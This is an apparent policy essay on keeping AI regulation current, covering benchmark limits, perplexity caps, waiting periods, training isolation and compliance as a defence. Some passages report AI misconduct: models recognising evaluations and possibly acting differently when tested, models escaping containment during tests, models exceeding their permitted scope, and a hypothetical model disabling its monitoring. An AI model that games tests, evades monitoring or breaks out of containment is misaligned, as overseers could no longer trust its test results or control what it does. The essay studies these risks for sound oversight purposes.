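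Developers normally want high scores. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% result without mentioning the setup. If that score had brought expensive legal duties, the company would have had a reason to report the 38.6% score instead. So how developers use benchmarks in advertising is a poor guide to how benchmarks would work as legal limits.

The results of tests with human participants also depend on effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a method in which novices simulate key steps in making a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. This comparison should remain useful after any particular puzzle stops being so, but the result will depend on how much time the novices have and how skilled they are at using AI.

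Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair with one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the evaluation the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. A model that behaved differently when it recognised a test could pass a safety evaluation and then misbehave in use, though these results don't prove that the models did behave differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluations. A test named in a statute would be unusually easy to recognise, because its questions and people's discussions of them would end up in training data.

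Developers can also train for a particular test, or keep trying until they get a good result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. The paper also shows how much familiarity with a test can raise a score. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. The site's operators disputed some of the paper's findings.

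Evaluations are still useful despite these problems. The funder Open Philanthropy argued, in a call for research proposals, that policies triggered by AI capabilities rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to support such policies. The problem has probably got worse since. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

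### Europe's unnamed benchmarks

The EU's AI Act avoids these problems by not naming a test. The Commission can use "indicators and benchmarks" to judge whether a model is capable enough to present systemic risk. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Under that wording, they must replace an old test when a better one appears, but somebody has to decide what the state of the art is.

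In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, released six studies by outside experts, meant to give the answer a scientific basis. One examined the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risks, and another proposed a way to identify high-impact capabilities. The others dealt with training compute, categories of general-purpose models, modified models, and a model's reach, which is roughly how widely people use it. The range of topics suggests that the Commission doesn't expect one score to settle whether a model presents systemic risk.

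Its timetable is also a good reason to keep scores out of legislation. The experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025, and the collection came out in October 2025, 13 months after they started. ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to near-saturation in less than half that time. Advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks can still be useful after such a delay, but a recommended passing score would probably be out of date.

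### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity avoids some of the weaknesses of benchmarks.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

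loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and perplexity = e^loss.

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. After pre-training, developers measure loss, also called log-perplexity, on text the model has not seen.

Pachocki reasoned that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He therefore suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that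 on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark score because it has no pass mark for a model to saturate and doesn't require testers to find the right prompt or harness. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered perplexity much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

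But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, he identified three drawbacks to using the measurement as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The index in the last column is a general measure of capability.

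| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. It would also have treated o1 as no more advanced than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

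Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can alter the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on text containing a Z is infinite, yet it can still be extremely capable. No company would do anything so crude, but one might find a subtler way to make its model look worse at prediction without making it much less useful.

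The third is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A cap might also slow progress less than people hope. Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the most capable open-weight reasoning models. A cap would therefore have removed at most about half the progress (the 95% interval for the share remaining was 35 to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap left them no other way to improve.

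Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The average loss per token is 0.90 if one company cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.72 if the other cuts it into 1,250, which looks close to Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem and reported that OpenAI employees called it easy to fix. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix the arithmetic, but a company whose score looked better without the correction would have little reason to ask for it. OpenAI and Anthropic also measured loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare only how fast each company's figure is falling.

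A numerical limit on perplexity could also become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but seven weeks at the new one, which would give a regulator very little time to find out what the new models can do.

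Kaplan would track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is sounder than relying on loss alone, but testers would still have to measure each one, and the difficulties of effort and recognition would remain. For now, the best legal use of perplexity would be a duty to report it, preferably on the same hidden text for every developer. A sudden drop would be a reason for the regulator to look more closely. Because perplexity is an imperfect measure, using it as a warning would do less damage than basing a ban on it.

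### Waiting before a stronger model builds the next

A similar measurement problem affects the proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, one of five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. The limit would require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post citing Reuters, contrasts this with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

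It is harder for an inspector to check whether a model is "much stronger" than whether 90 days have passed, and the choice of measure would decide which models had to wait. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, so a test based on perplexity would not have made any of them wait. On the capability index, they scored 130, 133 and 140. If the law defined "much stronger" as a gain of eight points over the previous model, neither upgrade would have counted, although together they added ten points. Developers could avoid the wait indefinitely by releasing improvements in small steps. The law should therefore compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

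It could also drop the comparison and make every new frontier model wait. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss a related choice about which uses of compute a law should restrict. They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work, and would rather include some harmless activity than miss something that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research. The equivalent here would be a short wait for every new model and a longer one for those that appear much stronger. A measurement error would then change how long a model waits, but every model would still have to wait.

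The law would also have to define what a model may do during the wait. Researchers need to run it to test it, and some will want it to help find its own flaws. If it also writes the software for training the next model, the wait has achieved nothing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, including the model run and the chip-hours used, and suggests that the same logs could help verify a waiting period. An auditor could then check whether a new model appears in records of research work where it was not allowed.

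Even the length of the minimum wait depends partly on the technology. At the pace since February, OpenAI's log-perplexity falls as much in 90 days as it previously did in about 21 months. That may justify a longer wait, because more can change before testing ends. But some tests need people to run experiments or read transcripts, and those take roughly as long as before. The minimum should be long enough for the slowest essential test, and the regulator should be able to extend it if the results are worrying.

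### Frontier training without live internet access

Some safeguards seem simple enough to write into law. OpenAI, for example, has adopted a rule that frontier training runs have no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The rule responds to an obvious danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face hack.

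This has a lot in its favour as a prescriptive rule. An inspector can check network connections without understanding how the model learns. Nobody has to predict which dangerous skill a model will acquire, because a model that can't reach an outside system can't damage it directly.

But a rule that covers only training is too narrow. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, as did the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in September. The OpenAI models also got out through a software flaw, so prohibiting a connection would not have been enough. A better rule would cover both training and testing, and require the developer to show that its containment works. It should leave the method open, because a barrier that stopped one model may not stop a more capable successor.

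A ban on internet access during training could also become too strict. Developers can use stored copies of websites to train agents to browse, but a copy can't reproduce everything, and a model that has practised only on copies may make more mistakes on real sites. If future models keep learning while people use them, their training would never end and the ban would keep them offline permanently, which most legislators would not have intended.

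The rule could instead require developers to keep a model disconnected from the outside world unless they first notify the regulator, explain why they want to connect it, and describe how staff would cut the connection. For the riskiest models, the regulator could require its consent, as ONR does at nuclear hold points. The fixed part of the rule would then apply to the decision to connect a model, which developers will probably still face after their containment methods change.

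### When developers choose their own tests

If a law doesn't name a test, a developer can choose one that its model will pass. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra shows why this is a concern. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This could be a great improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, and a score of 0% may mean either that the model behaves well or that the test has become too easy.

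A regulator could respond by fixing when developers must test and what they must disclose. It could require tests before a model first gets access to outside systems, before staff use it widely, and before release. The developer would report the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and any sign that the model recognised the test. It would also report results for every version it tried, which would reveal whether it had tested 27 versions and published only the best result. Alternatively, the regulator could keep a current list of tests that every developer must run.

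| Question | Fixed timing and disclosure | Regulator's list of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The developer | The regulator |
| How could a developer get round it? | Choose easy tests and describe them honestly | Train the model on the listed tests |
| Can outsiders compare companies? | Only if companies happen to use the same tests | Yes, if the setup is also the same |
| What expertise does the regulator need? | Enough to recognise a weak test | Enough to choose good tests and replace them |
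| What happens if the regulator falls behind? | Developers still report on current tests | Developers keep passing obsolete ones |

Disclosure is the safer starting point because it does less harm when a regulator is slow. It also gives outside experts something specific to criticise. However, a developer could disclose weak tests year after year, and a regulator that can only receive reports could do nothing about it. The regulator therefore needs the power to order a further test of a particular model, giving reasons for the order.

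A short list of tests would produce a common set of results for every company, which disclosure can't. Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle, at least for automated tests. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on its standard harness and about $17,000 on the adapted one. The regulator could publish the type of test but keep the tasks secret, so developers could prepare for the subject without training on the answers. It should run each test on more than one setup and use the result that shows the greatest danger.

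The list should be a minimum. If passing it gave a developer a legal presumption of safety, the developer would have good reason to stop there, even when its own staff suspected a danger the list did not cover.

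## Keeping fixed rules current without displacing the general duty

A regulator's list of tests can fail because nobody replaces the old tests or because developers stop doing anything that isn't on the list. Both things went wrong with the lifeboats on the *Titanic*. Under British rules from 1894, the number of boats a ship had to carry depended on its tonnage. The top category began at 10,000 tons and required 16 boats, at a time when the largest liners were about 13,000 tons. The *Titanic* was 46,000 tons and still needed only 16. Its owners fitted 20, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board when it sank in 1912. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible, could have changed the numbers without a new Act of Parliament, but had not done so.

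### Six ways to change a fixed rule

| Tool | Who decides | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the statute | The legislature | Often a year or more | Has to compete with everything else legislators want to do |
| Delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Roughly four to seven months from a finished draft | Nothing happens until the Commission starts |
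| Agency rulemaking | The regulator, after public comment | Months to many years | Open to challenge in court, and normally can't contradict the statute |
| Automatic indexing | Nobody, once the formula is in the law | None | A bad formula goes on producing bad numbers |
| Expiry date | The legislature, when it decides whether to renew | Known in advance | A useful rule can lapse |
| Guidance | The regulator | Weeks or months | Doesn't bind anyone, though companies may act as if it did |

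Amending a statute is usually slow, but the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act took just over eight months. The Act itself took more than three years to get from proposal to law. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The duties on high-risk systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August, so everyone involved had a reason to finish before then.

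A delegated act is meant to be quicker. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission explains that changes generally need the full legislative procedure, but that it can adapt certain parts itself. They include the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for systemic risk. The steps are:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally invites public comments on a draft for four weeks.
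2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.
3. Either of them can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect after publication.

### The European threshold since 2025

The figure of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, and people were questioning it before it had any legal effect. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) described how more efficient training, reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's output) were undermining compute thresholds.

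That July, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. In October, the Commission's science service published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study proposed regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

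The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Steptoe's list of the main changes in the July amendment does not include the threshold. On 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum a survey of technological developments, which covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by early December 2026.

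The EU finished a full legislative amendment in eight months, but more than 16 months of discussion have apparently produced no delegated act. This is probably because nothing forces the Commission to decide, as the length of the procedure can't explain the delay. The Commission has to review the list of high-risk uses every year, but it must adjust the compute threshold only "when necessary", and it decides when that is.

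Waiting has a measurable cost. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they grew by a factor of

5^(16.2 ÷ 12) ≈ 9

between the end of July 2025 and early December 2026. Raising the threshold tenfold now would therefore leave it about as far behind the frontier as it was when France and Germany complained.

A simple improvement would be to require the Commission to decide every year whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold, and to publish its decision with reasons even if nothing changes.

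A new threshold would not satisfy critics of the metric itself. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argued that relying on one quantity was a significant move away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't depend on a particular technology. The Act addresses this by letting the Commission use other criteria to designate models below the threshold. But the internal note listed those criteria among the Commission's lower priorities, although it was unclear whether that ruled out action in 2026. If the threshold is about to rise, the Commission should deal with the criteria first, because more models would then come into scope only through designation.

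### Recommendations in California, rules in New York

California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of frontier developer, but only the legislature can adopt them. Gluck gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the recommendations. If legislators passed a bill in autumn 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If the largest training run grew fivefold during 2027, a recommendation based on evidence from 2026 would already need checking by the time the law took effect.

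New York's regulator can make rules directly. It would publish a proposal, allow at least 60 days for comments and then adopt a final version. The whole process could take less than six months. This should help with matters the law leaves open, such as what an incident report must contain. It may not help with the compute threshold, because a regulation normally can't override a number in the statute. A legislature that wants the regulator to be able to change a number has to say so in the statute, as the EU did.

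Rulemaking power also doesn't guarantee speed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had the power to set workplace safety standards since 1971, but its standards took more than seven years on average to develop, according to a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals still date from 1971. OSHA tried to update several hundred of them at once in 1989, but a court struck down the new limits in 1992 because the agency had not justified each one separately.

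An AI regulator could face the same problem if companies challenged every update. The legislature can reduce the risk by stating what evidence an update needs. For a compute threshold, this might be published estimates of the compute used in recent training runs and of efficiency gains. The regulator would not have to prove that each affected model is dangerous.

### Indexing and expiry dates

Indexing a threshold keeps it current without a new decision each time. American companies must notify the government before large mergers, and from 1976 the main threshold was a deal worth $15 million. It stayed there for more than two decades, so as prices rose, the law covered deals that were smaller and smaller in real terms. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million and, from 2005, tied it to the size of the economy. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another vote.

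This works because the government publishes reliable figures for the economy and merging companies can't do much to change them. Training compute has no equivalent. One option is to write a growth rate into the law, but the rate may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises fivefold a year, while the largest run grows only 3.6-fold, the slower rate that might follow if training runs stop getting longer. After seven years the threshold will have gained on the frontier by a factor of

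(5 ÷ 3.6)⁷ ≈ 10.

If an indexed compute threshold rises slightly too fast each year, it will eventually catch up with the largest training run, and the rule will cover almost nothing. The error is easy to miss because it is small in any one year, so a regulator must be able to stop the increase. Dollar thresholds are better suited to indexing, and legislators could tie the $500 million revenue test in the state laws to inflation with little risk.

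The Commission's guidelines already contain a small example of indexing. If a company adapts a systemic-risk model and does not know how much compute the original developer used, it becomes the provider of the adapted model when its own training uses more than a third of the Act's threshold. That third is currently about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would automatically rise to 3.3 × 10²⁵ if the threshold were raised to 10²⁶. Whoever changes the threshold should check everything else that depends on it.

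An expiry date forces a decision by giving inaction consequences, but those consequences may fall on people other than those who failed to act. In July 2023 the legal authority for America's chemical plant security programme expired because Congress had not renewed it, although nobody had shown that the programme was obsolete. The programme covered about 3,200 sites where terrorists might steal or attack dangerous chemicals, and federal inspections under it stopped. An expiry date lets opponents end a rule by delaying the vote, without having to win an argument for repeal.

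Legislators can limit this damage by letting only the part of a rule tied to technology expire. For example, a named test could lapse after two years while the duty to evaluate models, the regulator's powers and the general duty stay in force. The developer would then have to choose a suitable test itself, which is better than having no obligation.

### Guidance instead of a binding template

Regulators can change guidance much more easily. In 2025 the Commission had to advise companies on how much training compute suggests that a model is general-purpose. It floated a figure of 10²² FLOP in a consultation paper, but within months the final guidelines, published on 18 July, raised it to 10²³, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The law firm expected the guidelines to keep evolving.

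The 2026 amendment made more use of guidance. Providers of high-risk AI systems must still monitor how those systems perform after sale and have a written plan for doing so. The original Act told the Commission to issue a binding template listing what each plan must include. Under the amendment, Steptoe explains, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

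The Commission said this would give businesses more flexibility, and the argument is reasonable. A system that sorts job applications and one that controls a power grid fail in different ways, so a compulsory template would be either too vague to help or wrong for many systems. But an inspector can no longer treat a missing item as a breach in itself, and has to argue that the plan is inadequate without it. A short binding list could have kept the items that don't vary much, such as who does the monitoring, how often they report and who can withdraw the system.

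Guidance can become outdated too. The Commission currently treats every version a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as a single model. It chose this approach for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good way to tell when a modified model becomes a new one. But models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission accepts that a version released now may also get this extra time. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to turn an old model into a much more capable one and still claim the extra time. The Commission can fix this by rewriting a few paragraphs, which is the main advantage of putting the interpretation in guidance.

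### Predictability and pressure to loosen

Companies need some warning before a threshold changes. A developer might plan a training run just below the threshold, spend months on it, and find before release that the threshold has dropped. The law could require six months' notice of a lower threshold and apply it only to training that starts afterwards. The Commission could still designate an individual model that looked dangerous in the meantime. A higher threshold needs less notice, since it only removes duties.

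If officials can tighten a rule quickly, they can also loosen it quickly. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, ideally before the duties began that August. Some independent experts recommended the same figure, so the companies' interest in the change didn't by itself make the request unreasonable. But by Kumar and Manning's April 2025 count, the change would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to two.

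The 2026 amendment contains a safeguard worth copying. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify when some duties on high-risk AI in regulated products can be limited. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this only where other EU law gives equal or higher protection and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Similarly, before raising the compute threshold, the Commission could be required to publish what it knows about the models that would drop out of scope.

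### How a floor becomes a ceiling

Updating a rule does not help if companies treat it as their whole obligation. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a "box-ticking attitude". Even a manager acting in good faith will spend a limited budget first on the fixed rules, since those are what an inspector will check. After a few years, the staff who know how to complete the checklist may outnumber those who think about what could go wrong.

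Even good guidance can have this effect. The EU Code asks developers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk, to give those people enough resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, offers practical priorities for all three, but a detailed checklist only for allocating responsibilities, where it found the greatest need for clarification. Allocation is also the easiest part to complete on paper, and a company could assign every role and still have nobody willing to delay a profitable release.

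Some companies go further and design their products around the wording of a rule. Volkswagen put test-detecting software in about 11 million cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. This was fraud, which the law already prohibited. Other manufacturers used methods they could at least try to defend. European law let them reduce emission controls where necessary to protect the engine, and some cars did so whenever the air was warmer than 33°C or colder than 15°C, as it is in much of Europe for much of the year. The EU's highest court ruled against this in 2022, after the cars had been on the road for years.

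AI rules can create similar incentives. The submission in the German lobby register pointed out one in the Commission's draft guidelines, which would have added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train it. A company whose model was just below the threshold might then avoid small safety modifications to stay there. If the original training used 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, further training equal to only about 0.5% of that would reach the threshold. An AI model may also recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect one.

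The last step is to use compliance as a legal defence. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a company took care, but not as proof. Legislatures sometimes go further. From 1996, a Michigan law protected drug manufacturers from most product liability claims if federal regulators had approved the drug. The state repealed it in 2023. A similar law for AI would make an official list of tests far more valuable to developers and give them a strong reason to oppose adding to the list.

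Some fixed rules are more likely than others to displace the general duty. Nobody is likely to argue that a model is safe because the company reported its last accident within 72 hours. Companies are much more likely to treat a list of safety tests as the most they have to do, because the list looks like a measure of safety.

### Clauses that keep the duty alive

The simplest remedy is a clause stating that meeting a fixed rule does not by itself satisfy the general duty. The EU Code comes close, since following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. In California and New York such a clause would have little effect, because neither state's frontier AI law contains a duty to reduce risk.

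OSHA's history shows why the wording matters. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm, and they must also follow OSHA's standards. Under OSHA's regulations, an employer that meets a standard has also met the general duty for whatever the standard covers. This rule could have protected employers who knew that a chemical limit from 1971 was too weak.

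In 1987 a federal appeals court closed part of that gap in a case about workers who cleaned army tanks with a dangerous solvent. It held that an employer who knows a standard is inadequate to protect its workers must do more than the standard requires. Under a similar duty to act on known risk, passing every test on the regulator's list would not excuse a frontier developer if its own staff had seen the model disabling its monitoring.

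The evidence that this works is mixed. The ruling gave OSHA a legal argument, but the agency has seldom used it against outdated chemical limits, and the general duty is difficult to enforce without a specific rule. In 2019 the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's decisions threw out a case over a roofer who had died after working in the heat. OSHA had no heat standard and failed to prove a breach of the general duty. A regulator therefore needs both the general duty and fixed rules, and an AI regulator that relied on the duty alone could lose cases in a similar way.

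A duty that covers only known risks also gives developers a reason not to look for others. The law can reduce that incentive by covering risks a developer should have known about, including any that a competent evaluation would have revealed. Someone would still have to judge what counts as competent.

Another remedy is to presume that a developer that has passed the required tests has met its general duty. The regulator could rebut that presumption and demand more only with specific evidence of danger. Article 82 of the AI Act already does something similar by letting national authorities order corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. European product safety law has for decades let authorities remove a dangerous product from sale even if it meets the relevant standard.

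The car industry offers the clearest evidence of actual improvement, which came as much from better testing as from better drafting. Researchers in West Virginia exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Cheating software was already banned, but regulators had rarely checked how cars performed outside the laboratory. From 2017 the EU required road tests as well as laboratory tests for new types of car, and emissions from new diesel cars in real driving fell sharply. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare a developer's test results with records of how the model behaves in use.

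Developers can object that these clauses remove the certainty that makes fixed rules attractive, since a company could follow every rule and still break the law. One answer is to exempt a developer from fines if it followed the rules in good faith and had no reason to think them inadequate, but still require it to fix the problem or stop using the model. Developers would then know in advance how to avoid fines, and the regulator could act on dangers that the rules had missed.
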